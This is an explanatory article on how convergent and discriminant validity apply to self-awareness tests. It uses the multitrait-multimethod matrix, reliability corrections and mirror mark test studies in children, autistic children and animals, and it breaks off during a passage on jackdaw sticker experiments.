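# Convergent and discriminant validity of self-awareness tests in people, animals and AI

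## What convergent and discriminant validity ask of a self-awareness test

A self-awareness test is a task or questionnaire from which researchers infer whether, or how well, a subject can represent itself. Depending on the test, the subject has to represent its body, knowledge, behaviour or internal states. In the mirror mark test, the best known, a child or an animal passes by using a mirror to find a mark on a part of its body that it cannot see directly. In confidence tests, people or monkeys signal how sure they are of an answer. Adults fill in questionnaires about how much they think about themselves, and researchers now also ask large language models to predict their own answers and describe their internal states.

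A subject can pass any of these tests for more than one reason. A clever subject with no self-awareness might solve the task as a puzzle, an eager one might succeed by trying harder, and a fluent one might produce the sentences that self-aware speakers produce. Psychologists had long faced the same problem with tests of personality and ability, and their standard method for handling it comes from Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Campbell and Fiske argued that a test must agree with quite different tests of the same property and must not agree too closely with tests of other properties.

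### Constructs, methods and rival traits

Self-awareness, like intelligence, is a construct, meaning a property that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from test results. Morin (2011), in *Self-Awareness Part 1*, defines it as the capacity to become the object of one's own attention, and lists many things a person can attend to, from emotions and memories to looks and mannerisms. A wider definition, the capacity to represent oneself, can include animals and language models, whatever their attention is like.

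Any test of a construct needs to be reliable, meaning that it gives the same subject much the same score each time. It also needs to be valid, because a test can measure the wrong thing very consistently. Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on a single scale. Both are agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, using methods as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. Giving a chimpanzee the mirror test on Monday and again on Friday checks reliability. Checking convergent validity, which is agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct, requires a second test that doesn't use a mirror.

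Discriminant validity is evidence that a test is not just measuring a different construct. Researchers usually express both kinds of evidence as correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means that two sets of scores have no linear relation, and a correlation of 1 means that either score determines the other exactly. The square of the correlation is the share of variance the two sets have in common, so tests that correlate at .50 share a quarter of their variance.

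The methods have to differ because of method variance, the part of a score that comes from how researchers give the test rather than from the property they want to measure. This part can be large. In a 1937 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, the psychologist Anderson measured hunger and thirst in male rats with an obstruction box and an activity wheel. Hunger scores from the two devices correlated .48. Hunger and thirst scores from the wheel correlated .87, about as closely as the wheel's hunger scores correlated on a retest (.83). The wheel's hunger scores were therefore highly reliable but barely distinguished hunger from thirst.

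No one can check a self-awareness test against self-awareness itself. *William Wimsatt, Donald Campbell, and the Idea of Robustness* (Thompson, 2026) recounts Campbell's view that psychologists can validate their measures only against other imperfect measures. In an unsent letter to the psychometrician Lee Cronbach, Campbell wrote that "something knowable in only one manner has untestable validity". On that view, repeating a mirror test on animals cannot establish what it measures if it is the only test used.

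A rival trait is a property other than self-awareness that could produce a pass. The most common are intelligence, motivation and language skill. Intelligence is a likely explanation wherever a subject can work out the solution to the task. Motivation matters most with animals and small children, who have no particular reason to cooperate. Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, reviewed studies in which macaques with high trait anxiety did worse at a learning task, and in which bolder chimpanzees and orangutans did better on problems about the physical world. They concluded that differences in emotion and motivation affect performance mainly through attention. Language skill is the main rival trait in nearly all research on human adults. Every measure that Morin surveyed, except recognition of one's own face, involves processing or producing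 words. The problem is greater with a language model, since everything it does in a test is text.

Two tests can also converge because a rival trait affects both. Schubiger and colleagues point out that an animal's scores may correlate across a whole battery of tasks because the same confound affects all of them. If eager animals do well both at the mirror test and at a task in which they must notice that their own body is in the way, eagerness will make the two sets of scores correlate. Convergent evidence therefore means little until researchers have measured the rival traits too.

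### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske's device for doing both jobs at once is a table of correlations among at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. They treated every test as a trait-method unit, a particular trait joined to a particular way of measuring it. In the table one can then compare tests that share a trait, tests that share a method, and tests that share neither. They read it by four criteria, in this order:

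1. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. That correlation should be higher than the correlation of either measure with a different trait measured by a different method.
3. It should also be higher than the correlations between different traits that share a method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method researchers use. If trait A lies closer to B than to C in questionnaires, it should do so in behaviour as well.

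The first criterion concerns convergent validity, and the other three concern discriminant validity. One of those three is a comparison with tests that share neither trait nor method. Published tests often failed it, although it looks too easy to be worth stating.

The classic failure of discriminant validity is relevant to self-awareness because it also involved a plausible new trait whose test scores might simply reflect intelligence. In 1936 the psychologist R. L. Thorndike compared the parts of a social intelligence test with those of a test of "mental alertness", in effect an intelligence test. Campbell and Fiske arranged six of the subtests as a matrix with three methods (memory, comprehension and vocabulary). The social subtests correlated with one another at .30, .23 and .31, and the alertness subtests at .38, .48 and .58. Social subtests correlated with alertness subtests of a different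 format at between .29 and .40, or .33 on average. A person's score on one social subtest therefore predicted their other social scores, if anything, slightly less well than it predicted their alertness scores, and the data gave no support for social intelligence as a separate dimension.

A smaller matrix in the same paper shows how ratings can fail to separate two rival traits. It comes from a 1956 study by Mayo, in which peers rated the intelligence and effort of 166 people, and both traits were also measured objectively. Rated effort correlated .40 with measured effort. Rated intelligence correlated .46 with measured intelligence, but it also correlated .46 with measured effort. The two objective measures correlated at only .10, while the two ratings correlated at .66, so much of each rating reflected the peers' general good or bad impression of the person. Teachers' or keepers' ratings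 are likely to have the same problem when used to rule out motivation as an explanation of a self-awareness score.

Campbell and Fiske set no cut-off for how high a convergent correlation should be, but their data offer a comparison. They analysed ratings of 124 clinical psychology students on 22 traits, a data set they thought typical of the best validity then available from personality ratings. For the four best traits, students' self-ratings correlated with their teammates' ratings at between .31 and .46. By that standard, a correlation of .40 between two genuinely different tests of self-awareness would be an ordinary success.

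Agreement between two clearly distinct methods is a satisfactory minimum for convergent validity. Tests of discriminant validity have no natural end, because researchers can show only that a trait differs from the other traits they measured, not from every other trait. A self-awareness test that researchers have shown does not measure intelligence may still measure motivation. If two self-awareness tests do not converge, it may be that neither measures self-awareness, that only one does, or that self-awareness is not a single trait. The last possibility is a serious one, since an animal that represents its own body well may not represent its own knowledge well.

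### An invented matrix, worked through

Suppose researchers measure self-awareness and intelligence in a large group of children, each in two ways. S1 is a behavioural test of self-awareness and I1 is a set of puzzles that measures intelligence, so both are based on what the child does. S2 and I2 are parents' reports of the child's self-awareness and intelligence. The numbers that follow are invented.

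| Invented correlations | S1 | I1 | S2 | I2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: self-awareness, behaviour | – | | | |
| I1: intelligence, behaviour | .55 | – | | |
| S2: self-awareness, report | .45 | .38 | – | |
| I2: intelligence, report | .40 | .60 | .50 | – |

The two self-awareness measures correlate at .45, near the top of the range for self-ratings and teammates' ratings in the students. A journal article that reported only this number would look like a successful validation. The correlation is also higher, as it should be, than those between tests that share neither trait nor method, though only narrowly (.45 against .40 and .38).

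The next criterion is that two measures of the same trait should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits made by the same method. The behavioural self-awareness test correlates .55 with the behavioural intelligence test, and the parents' two reports correlate .50 with each other. Both figures exceed .45, the correlation between the two measures of self-awareness, so the self-awareness test fails. A child's score on S1 predicts its performance on puzzles better than it predicts its parents' report of its self-awareness. Intelligence passes, because its two measures correlate .60, which is higher than every other figure in the table. We cannot apply the last criterion here, because with only two traits each method yields one correlation between traits, which leaves no pattern to compare.

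In the matrix, self-awareness and intelligence correlate at about .39 when measured by different methods and at .50 to .55 when measured by the same method. The increase indicates method variance. The remaining .39 could come from a real link between the traits or from a self-awareness test that partly measures intelligence, and the matrix alone is not enough to separate the two.

A partial correlation gives another view of the same data. It estimates how closely two scores would still agree among subjects who did not differ on some third score. The manual of a widely used statistics package, SAS's *The CORR Procedure*, gives the formula for scores x and y with z held constant:

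r(xy, holding z) = [r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)] ÷ √[(1 − r(xz)²) × (1 − r(yz)²)]

With S1 as x, S2 as y and I1 as z, the numerator is .45 − (.55 × .38), or .241, and the denominator is √(.6975 × .8556), or about .773. The partial correlation is therefore about .31. Holding both intelligence measures constant, using the extended formula in the same manual, lowers it to about .30. The variance that the two self-awareness tests share falls from 20% to around 10%.

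Controlling for intelligence therefore removes about half the shared variance. The rest may not reflect self-awareness, because it still includes the effects of motivation and language. It also includes some effect of intelligence if the puzzles measure intelligence imperfectly. If the reliability of I1 were only .70, the correlation after controlling for true intelligence would be closer to .23. Whether to control for intelligence at all is disputed, since representing oneself may require some intelligence.

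### When a low correlation misleads

Between two self-awareness tests a low correlation looks like bad news, and between a self-awareness test and an intelligence test it looks like good news. It may be neither. Noise in the tests pulls every correlation towards zero, and the usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected r = observed r ÷ √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

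If a self-awareness test has a reliability of .40 and an intelligence test has a reliability of .90, an observed correlation of .30 between them corresponds to a correlation of .50 between the underlying traits. The correction divides .30 by .60, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A researcher who reported the .30 as evidence of discriminant validity would overstate how distinct the traits are, because the correlation is low partly due to measurement error.

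Correcting for unreliability sometimes still leaves a correlation too low to show convergent validity. Campbell and Fiske reprinted a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's courtesy by peer ratings, with a reliability of .82, and by a word-association test, with a reliability of .28. The two measures correlated at .13. The correction doubles that to about .27, still far below the correlations of .63 to .78 between peers' ratings of different traits.

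The formula requires known reliabilities, which are often missing for animals. Schubiger and colleagues found that researchers have rarely examined whether primate tests are reliable or valid, and that the few results vary. Tamarins' scores correlated rather weakly between sessions of a task, while chimpanzees that repeated 13 tasks after two years performed much as before overall.

Correcting for reliability can even change the conclusion drawn from the invented matrix. Suppose the self-awareness tests are less reliable, at .70 for S1 and .60 for S2, compared with .85 for I1 and .90 for I2. The corrected correlations are then .69 between S1 and S2, .71 between S1 and I1, and .68 between S2 and I2. These are nearly equal, whereas the uncorrected matrix clearly failed. Campbell and Fiske warned that low reliability in one test can exaggerate the apparent method variance in another, but they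 had no systematic remedy and judged the matrix by eye.

In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) correct the matrix for measurement error. They measure each combination of trait and method with several questions or tasks, fit a statistical model that separates what those items have in common from the error in each, and compute the matrix from the common parts. The resulting latent correlations estimate how the traits would correlate if the tests had no measurement error. The model also gives a standard error for each comparison, which lets researchers test whether a same-trait correlation exceeds the correlations it is compared with by more than chance would explain.

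Their worked example uses 18,047 eighth-grade students from Australia, Hong Kong, Slovenia and the United States. It covers five traits, including academic self-concept, motivation and achievement, in each of five school subjects. Correlations for the same trait in different subjects averaged .43. They were .28 higher than correlations between different traits in different subjects, but only .04 higher than correlations between different traits in the same subject, and in mathematics they were no higher. With so many students, a margin of .04 is statistically secure but still very small. The example illustrates the procedure but doesn't show strong convergence, because it treats school subjects as the methods. A correlation of .43 between self-concept in physics and in chemistry, for example, would mean that the trait carries over between subjects, and both scores would come from the same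 kind of questionnaire.

Marsh and colleagues also treat traits and methods as interchangeable. Self-concept in mathematics correlated .51 with self-concept in physics and .35 with extrinsic motivation in mathematics. That difference of .16 supports the claim that self-concept is a coherent trait, but counts against the claim that attitudes to mathematics form a coherent whole. What counts as contamination therefore depends on what a test is meant to measure. Fluency is a nuisance in a self-awareness questionnaire, but a language test is designed to measure it.

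Testing convergent and discriminant validity takes a lot of data. Marsh and colleagues recommend at least two traits and two methods, three or more items for each combination, and more than 200 subjects. Studies of great apes rarely have close to that many subjects. With 20 animals, an observed correlation of .45 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to .74. With 200, the interval is about .33 to .55. A narrow sample can also hide correlations, because intelligence cannot correlate with anything if every subject is about equally intelligent.

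Pass/fail tests have a further limit, which has nothing to do with noise. If one test is much harder than the other, their correlation cannot reach 1 even when the same ability decides both. Ekström (2011), in *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate*, gives the ceiling. Where p is the pass rate on the harder test and q the pass rate on the easier one,

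highest possible r = √[p × (1 − q) ÷ (q × (1 − p))]

Suppose 30% of subjects pass one test and 80% pass the other. In the best case, out of every 100 subjects, 30 pass both tests, 50 pass only the easier one, and 20 fail both. Even then, the formula gives only √(.06 ÷ .56), or about .33. A reader who saw that figure without the pass rates would conclude that the tests were only weakly related.

An alternative, the tetrachoric correlation, assumes that each pass or fail reflects a cutoff on a normally distributed ability, and estimates the correlation between the two abilities. For the 30% and 80% example it would be 1. The two measures often differ widely in real data too. For 2,081 smallpox patients classed by vaccination and survival, Ekström reports an ordinary correlation of .3 and a tetrachoric one of .6. The statistician George Udny Yule objected to tetrachoric figures of this kind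 in 1912, arguing that the dead are all equally dead. His objection has some force for the mirror test. The tetrachoric correlation makes sense if self-recognition comes in degrees and a pass marks a cutoff on that scale, but its assumption is false if a subject either has self-recognition or lacks it. At any given pair of pass rates, the two measures rise and fall together and reach zero at the same point, so the choice between them affects how strong an association looks but not whether there is one.

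### Correlational checks and experimental controls

A matrix, a partial correlation and a latent correlation are correlational checks that show whether the self-awareness score rises and falls with a rival trait across subjects. An experimental control changes the task to find out whether a subject could pass using the rival trait alone.

Schubiger and colleagues describe a memory experiment on marmosets that shows how a control works. The monkeys had to remember a location over delays of various lengths. The experimenters added an easy session at the beginning and another at the end, both with no delay, which required the same willingness to work but hardly any memory. The marmosets beat chance in both easy sessions but did worse in the second. This suggests that they were no longer fully motivated, and that some of their errors on the late trials of the main task may not have been failures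 of memory. A self-awareness researcher can likewise add a version of the task that needs equal effort, intelligence or fluency but no representation of oneself. For an ape, that might be a mark it can see without a mirror. For a language model's predictions about itself, it might be a second model that predicts the first model's behavior from the same evidence.

Evidence from correlations and evidence from controls can conflict. A task that no subject could pass without self-awareness may still correlate with intelligence, because more intelligent subjects grasp more quickly what the experimenter wants. The correlation would count against the task, even though it would do well under a control. Conversely, if intelligence alone is enough to pass and every subject in the sample has enough of it, the correlation is near zero even though the test is worthless as a measure of self-awareness.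 Correlational checks also need many subjects who differ from one another, whereas controls can be informative with a handful, which is why they dominate work on apes.

A control is useful only to the extent that it separates the two traits, which can be very hard when one of them is language. Morin considers an experiment on whether people need inner speech to think about themselves. The experimenter would block inner speech, for instance by having participants repeat a word, and see whether their self-awareness scores drop. If the self-awareness measure is itself verbal, scores could drop because participants lost a tool for thinking about themselves, or just because they had trouble with the words of the test.

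## The mirror mark test in children, checked against mental age and language

A toddler can pass the mirror mark test without saying or understanding a word, so language ability can't affect the score as directly as it does in a questionnaire. It may still affect the score indirectly, because toddlers who talk more tend to be more developed in other ways. The test targets one narrow kind of self-awareness, a child's representation of its own body, mainly of how its face looks.

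### The procedure and the usual age of passing

Gordon Gallup introduced the mirror mark test with chimpanzees in 1970, and Beulah Amsterdam published a version for infants in 1972. *Distinguishing three levels in explicit self-awareness* (Legrain, Cleeremans and Destrebecqz, 2010) describes the test in four steps. First, the child looks in a mirror. An adult then secretly puts a coloured mark on the child's face, often while pretending to wipe the child's nose. During a short period without the mirror, the experimenter checks that the child has not felt the mark. Finally, the mirror comes back, and the child passes by reaching for the mark on their own face. A child who touches the glass or treats the reflection as a playmate fails. Under the usual scoring, a child who stares at the mark and does nothing also fails.

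Edison's master's thesis on toddlers in Newfoundland, *The Development of Visual Self-Recognition in Infancy*, reviews earlier studies in which infants began to pass the mirror mark test at 15 to 18 months and most passed by 21 to 24 months. *A longitudinal study of the emerging self* (Kristen-Antonow, Sodian and colleagues, 2015) reports results for 69 children in Munich who took the test at almost exactly 24 months. Overall, 68% passed, but the rate was 85% for girls and only 51% for boys.

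Edison also describes experimental controls that support the usual interpretation of a pass. In a 1990 study by Bullock and Lütkenhaus, no infant without a mark touched its face when it saw its reflection. In earlier work, some infants had wiped their own faces after seeing a mark on their mother or another baby, so a pass might have meant only that the child wondered whether it had a mark too. Johnson tested this in 1983 with video images. Infants of 18 months or more reached for their own noses when they saw themselves marked on the screen, but seldom when the marked baby was someone else. These results make accident and imitation unlikely explanations, but a pass could still reflect a general level of development that brings many skills with it.

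A single pass or fail is a rough measurement at this age. Edison tested ten children at home every two weeks from 15 to 23 months. On average, they first passed at 17.1 months but did not pass three times in a row until 19.1 months. One boy touched the mark at 15.5 months, but from 16.5 to 18.5 months he only stared or looked embarrassed. Such inconsistency lowers the test's correlations with other measures, including other tests of the self.

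### Agreement with other tests of the self

Almost every skill improves in the second year. Vocabulary, pretend play, sorting and problem-solving all advance between 18 and 24 months, so the older children in a mixed-age sample will tend to do better on any two tests. In Edison's main sample of 90 toddlers, ten for each month of age from 15 to 23, age accounted for about 40% of the variance in passing the mark test and about 25% of the variance in using words such as "me" and "mine". If age were the only thing linking the two, they would still correlate at about .32 (the square root of .40 times the square root of .25). A researcher who ignored age could mistake that for modest evidence of convergent validity.

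Edison also asked the toddlers to pick out their own photograph from among those of other infants. Until 21 months, different numbers of children passed the different tasks, and Edison concluded that the abilities develop independently. This doesn't follow, because the statistic used, Cochran's Q, tests whether equal numbers of children pass each task, while convergence depends on whether the same children pass. Two tests of one ability will have different pass rates if one is harder. Edison also found that 86% of the children fitted a fixed order, with the mirror first, then pronouns, then the photograph. A single developing sense of self could produce this order, but so could three unrelated skills that children acquire at different ages.

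The same data are more useful for testing whether the mark test measures knowledge of how mirrors work. Edison silently lowered a toy above each child's head, where the child could see it only in the mirror, and noted whether the child turned to find it. Children who turned were about as likely to pass the mark test as those who didn't (the correlation works out to about .05 in absolute value). Children with a lot of exposure to mirrors at home also did no better than the rest. Both results count against the idea that toddlers pass because they are good with mirrors, although performance on the toy task followed no clear pattern with age, and the task may be a poor measure of that knowledge.

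Legrain and colleagues report results for 28 children aged 22 to 32 months on three tasks meant to measure three levels of self-awareness. The first was a standard mark test with a sticker on the forehead. In the second, the child saw four photographs, one of itself and three of similar-looking children from the same nursery, and had to answer "Where are you?" by pointing. In the third, groups of three children put on animal masks and looked at themselves in a mirror. One to three days later, each child saw pictures of four masks and had to point to the one it had worn. Success rates were 93% for the mirror task, 84% for the photograph task and 62% for the mask task. Most children who passed a later task had also passed the earlier ones, and Legrain and colleagues took this as support for a developmental scale.

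Their table of individual results allows a more direct check on convergence. If passing the photograph task requires two correct answers out of two, 21 children passed it, and all 21 had also passed the mirror task. The correlation between the two tasks is .48, the highest value possible at those pass rates. But only two of the 28 children failed the mirror task, and the whole correlation depends on both of them having also failed the photograph task, which would happen by chance about one time in 18. The correlation between the mirror and mask tasks is .02. The order of difficulty is also weak evidence. Two of the 28 children broke the order, but only about five would be expected to break it even if the three tasks were completely unrelated, because nearly everyone passed the mirror task.

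Legrain and colleagues acknowledge that the later tasks may simply be harder. They doubt that language explains the differences, because every child had first pointed correctly to pictures of familiar objects, and because the photograph and mask tasks used the same question. Memory is harder to rule out. They inferred that the children remembered the masks but confused their own appearance with that of others, because most wrong answers in the mask task were masks that other children had worn. But a child who remembered the three masks and forgot who wore which would make the same mistakes.

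The Munich study comes closer to a proper test because all the children were the same age when they looked in the mirror. At four, they took a delayed version in which an experimenter secretly put a sticker on the child's forehead during a game, played back a video of the game minutes later, and scored how readily the child reached for the sticker. Mirror performance at two correlated .26 with this score in 49 children, with a 95% confidence interval from about −.02 to .50. Holding verbal intelligence constant makes almost no difference (.27 by the formula for partial correlations), and holding sex constant lowers the correlation to .23. This is slightly below an ordinary success by the standard of Campbell and Fiske's personality ratings, but two years is a long gap for a pass/fail test whose results fluctuate from one fortnight to the next.

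Among children of the same age, the mark test is inconsistently related to social behaviour. In the Munich sample, infants who looked away more at nine months when an adult's face suddenly went blank were more likely to pass the mark test at two (.29). Their response at 12 months to an adult who copied them was unrelated to passing the mark test (.09), but it predicted performance on the delayed video test. Kristen-Antonow and colleagues review studies of imitation in the second year. Two studies, with children of 18 and 19 months, linked imitation to mirror self-recognition. Another found no relation, although the two abilities emerged at around the same age.

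### Questionnaires for caregivers

Research in which an adult describes the child gives much higher figures. In the Self-Concept Questionnaire, devised by Stipek and colleagues in 1990, a caregiver answers questions about the child's self-recognition, self-description and self-evaluation, emotional responses to wrongdoing, and autonomy. In *The me beyond the mirror* (2025), researchers at the University of Dundee used it for 199 children aged 14 to 54 months. Age, attachment, pretend play, imitation, self-regulation and kindness to others together accounted for over 60% of the variance in self-concept scores, which is equivalent to a correlation of nearly .8 between the actual scores and those predicted from these measures.

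In that comparison, the same caregiver judged both how well a child understood itself and how much it pretended, imitated and helped. A caregiver who thinks of a child as advanced may rate it highly on everything, much as the peers in Mayo's study did when they rated intelligence and effort. The sample also ran from 14 months to four and a half years, and almost any two measures of development will correlate across so wide an age range.

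*The multifaceted self in development*, Goncharova's doctoral thesis on the same number of children from the same university, shows that little of the agreement is specific. Age and the cognitive measures accounted for 57% of the variance in self-concept scores, age and the social measures for 60%, and all of them together for 63.9%. The social measures therefore add about 7 percentage points to the cognitive ones, and the cognitive measures add about 4 to the social ones. Either set, with age, can account for the remaining 53 points. Age, general maturity or the caregiver's overall impression of the child would each produce such overlap. Goncharova also followed 74 children for three months and found that pretend play at the start did not predict later self-concept scores, although the two were strongly linked when caregivers reported both at once.

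Goncharova left the question about the mark test out of the parent questionnaire because the answers had too little in common with answers to the other items. This may be due more to the question than to the test, since many parents have presumably never put a spot on their child's nose and watched the child in front of a mirror. Still, a high score on the questionnaire is not evidence that a child would pass the mark test.

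Whether a correlation appears sometimes depends on the method. *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos* contrasts one study, in which toddlers' concern for people in distress correlated with mothers' reports of self-recognition, with two that used recognition tasks and found no relation. Helping did correlate with self-recognition. In the Dundee data, children with stronger attachment bonds had higher self-concept scores. But according to Edison, Lewis, Brooks-Gunn and Jaskir found in 1985 that insecurely attached infants passed the mark test earlier than securely attached ones. Under Campbell and Fiske's fourth criterion, two measures of the same trait should relate to other traits in the same way, but these two relate to attachment in opposite ways.

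### Mental age

A child's mental age is the age at which typical children perform at the same level on standard developmental tests. In typical toddlers, mental age rises almost in step with actual age, so researchers can barely separate the effects of the two. They can separate them better by testing children with delayed development, whose mental age is lower than their actual age. Mans, Cicchetti and Sroufe reported in 1978 that children with Down syndrome passed the mark test at a much later age than other children, but at about the same mental age. According to Edison, the children with Down syndrome who passed in that study and in a later one all had a mental age of at least 15 months.

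Studies of autistic children can also help separate the effects of general delay from those of social impairment. Psychiatrists in the 1950s and 1960s often described autistic children as unable to distinguish themselves from others, and some diagnostic criteria of the time included a missing sense of personal identity. Autistic children have social difficulties whatever their general level of development, and some also have severe general delay. If the mark test depends on whatever underlies the social difficulties, autistic children should tend to fail it even at mental ages at which other children pass, but if it depends on general development, they should pass once their mental age is high enough.

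Ferrari and Matthews (1983), in *Self-Recognition Deficits in Autism*, tested 15 autistic children aged three to ten, all with severe or profound intellectual disability. They estimated each child's mental age with a standard infant or preschool test, and a week later put purple rouge on the child's nose. Eight children passed by touching their noses. Of the other seven, three touched the mirror, as if the rouge were on the glass, and four avoided or ignored the reflection. The children who passed were about as old as those who failed (8.2 and 7.7 years on average), but their mental age was higher, averaging 38 months compared with 22. The difference corresponds to a correlation of about .55 between mental age and passing. With 15 children, the confidence interval runs from about .06 to .83.

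Ferrari and Matthews concluded that failure reflects general delay, not a deficit specific to autism. Their data support a role for general delay but are less convincing in ruling out a role for autism. The seven children who failed had an average mental age of 22 months, at which many typical toddlers pass, and they varied widely around that average, so general delay doesn't obviously explain all seven failures. They also had no comparison group of non-autistic children with the same mental ages, which the study needed to show that autism made no difference.

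Dawson and McKissick (1984), in *Self-recognition in autistic children*, gave the mark test to 15 autistic children aged four to six, and 13 passed. The two who failed were also the only two who did poorly on tasks testing object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists. If the two abilities were unrelated, the chance of such a match would be 1 in 105, but the finding rests on only two children. Imitation of gestures was not consistently related to self-recognition. This makes the object permanence result more informative, because a child who is generally behind might be expected to do badly at imitation too.

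Spiker and Ricks published a third study in 1984. *Delayed self-recognition in children with autism spectrum disorder* (Lind and Bowler, 2009) cites it and the other two as evidence that autistic children can pass at a mental age of 18 months. Edison notes that in Spiker and Ricks's study, and in Dawson and McKissick's, autistic children showed almost no emotion at the mirror, even when they wiped the rouge off at once. Typical toddlers are commonly embarrassed when they pass, and researchers have used this embarrassment as convergent evidence that the child knows the mark is on its own nose. Evidently a child can locate the mark on itself without being embarrassed.

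A later study fits less well with general delay as the full explanation. In *Self representation in children with and without Autism Spectrum Disorders* (2012), 55% of 20 autistic children recognised themselves in the mirror, compared with all 66 typically developing children. Every autistic child had a mental age of at least two, and the researchers concluded that mental age alone could not explain the deficit. That minimum does not settle the question, because at the pass rate of the Munich two-year-olds, about 14 out of 20 children with a mental age of exactly 24 months would pass. Eleven of the autistic children did, and chance could easily explain a shortfall of three. However, 24 months was the lower limit, and any children well above it should have done better than the Munich toddlers. The result therefore suggests that autism has some effect of its own on the test, but gives little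 idea of how large it is.

The 2012 study also found that autistic children with better self-representation scores had better social interaction scores on a standard diagnostic assessment. The self-representation measure combined the mirror test with pretend play and pronoun use, so the mirror test may contribute little to the correlation. The correlation still fits the idea that social factors matter in addition to general development.

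A mental age of around 15 to 18 months appears to be necessary but not sufficient for passing. When a child below that level fails, general developmental delay is enough to explain the failure, which therefore provides little evidence about self-awareness in particular. Mental age does not explain many of the failures above that level. About a third of the typical two-year-olds in Munich failed, as did nearly half of the autistic children with mental ages of two or more. Some of these failures are probably due to measurement error, and some may occur because the child doesn't care about a spot on its nose.

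### Language

Toddlers who pass the mark test know more words than those who fail. Edison had vocabulary questionnaires from the parents of 74 of the 90 children. The children who passed could say 140 words on average, and those who failed could say 74. Since the passers were also older, Edison tried to separate the effect of language from that of age by comparing children who passed at 15 to 17 months with a group aged 21 to 23 months. The younger group averaged 76 words and the older one 202, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Edison inferred that language plays a part in self-recognition. This inference is weak, because a gap of 126 words is what one would expect from age, and the lack of statistical significance does not show that there was no difference. To separate the two effects, Edison needed to compare passers and non-passers of the same age.

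Ferrari and Matthews found a clearer difference. On a five-point scale, teachers rated language understanding at an average of 4.25 for the autistic children who passed and 1.71 for those who failed. The averages for spoken language were 3.50 and 1.57. The statistical evidence was stronger for both of these differences than for the difference in mental age. But the teachers' ratings of spoken language correlated .87 with their ratings of overall cognitive functioning, so the teachers barely distinguished the two. Ferrari and Matthews suspected that the teachers were judging general ability largely by how well a child talked. With only 15 children, they could not separate language from mental age statistically.

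The Munich study, which tested all the children at the same age, found no link between mirror performance at two and verbal intelligence at four (r = −.03, 54 children). The confidence interval, from about −.30 to .24, rules out a strong correlation, positive or negative. But the verbal test came two years after the mirror test, and vocabulary at two might still be related to mark test performance. The 2012 autism study found no relation between self-representation and communication scores, but with 20 children a correlation must reach about .44 to be statistically significant.

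To control for language, Lind and Bowler compared 30 autistic children with 30 others of the same age and verbal mental age, measured with a picture vocabulary test. The children watched a video, recorded about three minutes earlier, of the experimenter putting a sticker on their head. All 30 comparison children reached for the sticker at some point, as did 25 of the autistic children. Three of the other five also failed with live video, and without those three the difference between the groups was not significant. But when the experimenter asked who was on the screen, 8 of 29 autistic children gave their own name instead of saying "me", compared with 2 of 30 in the other group. The autistic children were also worse at reporting another person's false belief.

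Children with equal vocabularies can therefore differ in how pronoun use relates to self-recognition, which is a reason not to treat "me" and "mine" as interchangeable with mirror self-recognition when looking for convergent evidence. The result applies less directly to the mark test because the children were older and the task was different. Lind and Bowler caution that some children may have solved the task by simply searching for the sticker, especially after the experimenter had asked them to find it.

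Current evidence suggests that language is a weaker rival explanation for passing the mark test than mental age. The comparisons that found a link between language and passing did not control for age or general ability, and there was no link in the one sample of toddlers who were all the same age. To settle this, researchers would need to give the mark test, a vocabulary test and a non-verbal developmental test to a few hundred toddlers within a few weeks of the same age, and repeat the mark test at least once.

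## The mirror mark test and the motivation to touch the mark

A subject needs more than self-recognition to pass the mirror mark test. Scientific American's *Kids (and Animals) Who Fail Classic Mirror Tests* describes the last step as realising that the mark shouldn't be there and trying to remove it. A toddler who usually has food on its face may recognise itself and still leave the mark alone. An animal that often scratches its face will sometimes scratch the marked spot, whether or not it recognises itself. Motivation to touch the face is therefore an alternative explanation for both passes and failures.

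### Controls for interest, feel and habit

To find out whether a subject cares about marks at all, experimenters put one where it can see it without a mirror, such as the wrist or belly. Gallup and others introduced this control in 1980, according to Gallup, Anderson and Shillito, in *The Mirror Test*. To find out whether the subject would touch its face anyway, they watch it for a period with the mark on but no mirror. They may also use a sham mark, which means going through the motions of marking and leaving nothing visible, or using a mark that matches the skin, fur or feathers. Each explanation of a pass or a failure predicts a different pattern of touching:

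| Subject | Mark seen directly | Face mark, no mirror | Face mark, mirror | Sham mark, mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises itself and cares about marks | touches | no | touches | no |
| Recognises itself but doesn't care about marks | no | no | no | no |
| Cares about marks but doesn't recognise itself | touches | no | no | no |
| Feels the mark | touches | touches | touches | touches if the sham feels the same |
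| Often touches its face anyway | either | touches | touches | touches |

A subject may not touch a mark it can see only in a mirror because it doesn't recognise itself or because it doesn't care about marks. Repeating the mirror test can't distinguish these explanations without a control in which the subject can see the mark directly, where only a subject that cares about marks would touch it.

The period without a mirror also has a weakness, because it usually comes first. In his original experiment, Gallup marked chimpanzees under anaesthetic, and they rarely touched the marks until he brought the mirror back. The psychologist Heyes objected in 1994 that the chimpanzees might still have been drowsy during the period without the mirror. On this account, they would have touched their faces more as the drug wore off, and would sometimes have touched the marks by chance.

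Gallup and colleagues reply that researchers sometimes wait more than 24 hours after the anaesthetic, and that chimpanzees have also passed the test without one. Their best evidence is a 1997 experiment by Povinelli and colleagues, who counted touches to the marked eyebrow and ear and to the unmarked ones on the other side. The chimpanzees touched the marked side almost exclusively, whereas a general increase in face-touching would have affected both sides.

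### Marks that a subject can feel

Experimenters often mark birds with stickers, which the birds may be able to feel. Prior and colleagues reported that two of five magpies scratched off coloured stickers from under their beaks when they had a mirror, but seldom tried to without one. Soler, Pérez-Contreras and Peralta-Sánchez (2014), in *Mirror-Mark Tests Performed on Jackdaws Reveal Potential Methodological Problems*, followed almost the same procedure with nine jackdaws. Each bird had eight 20-minute sessions in a box with either a mirror or grey cardboard, and wore either a bright or a black sticker on its throat.

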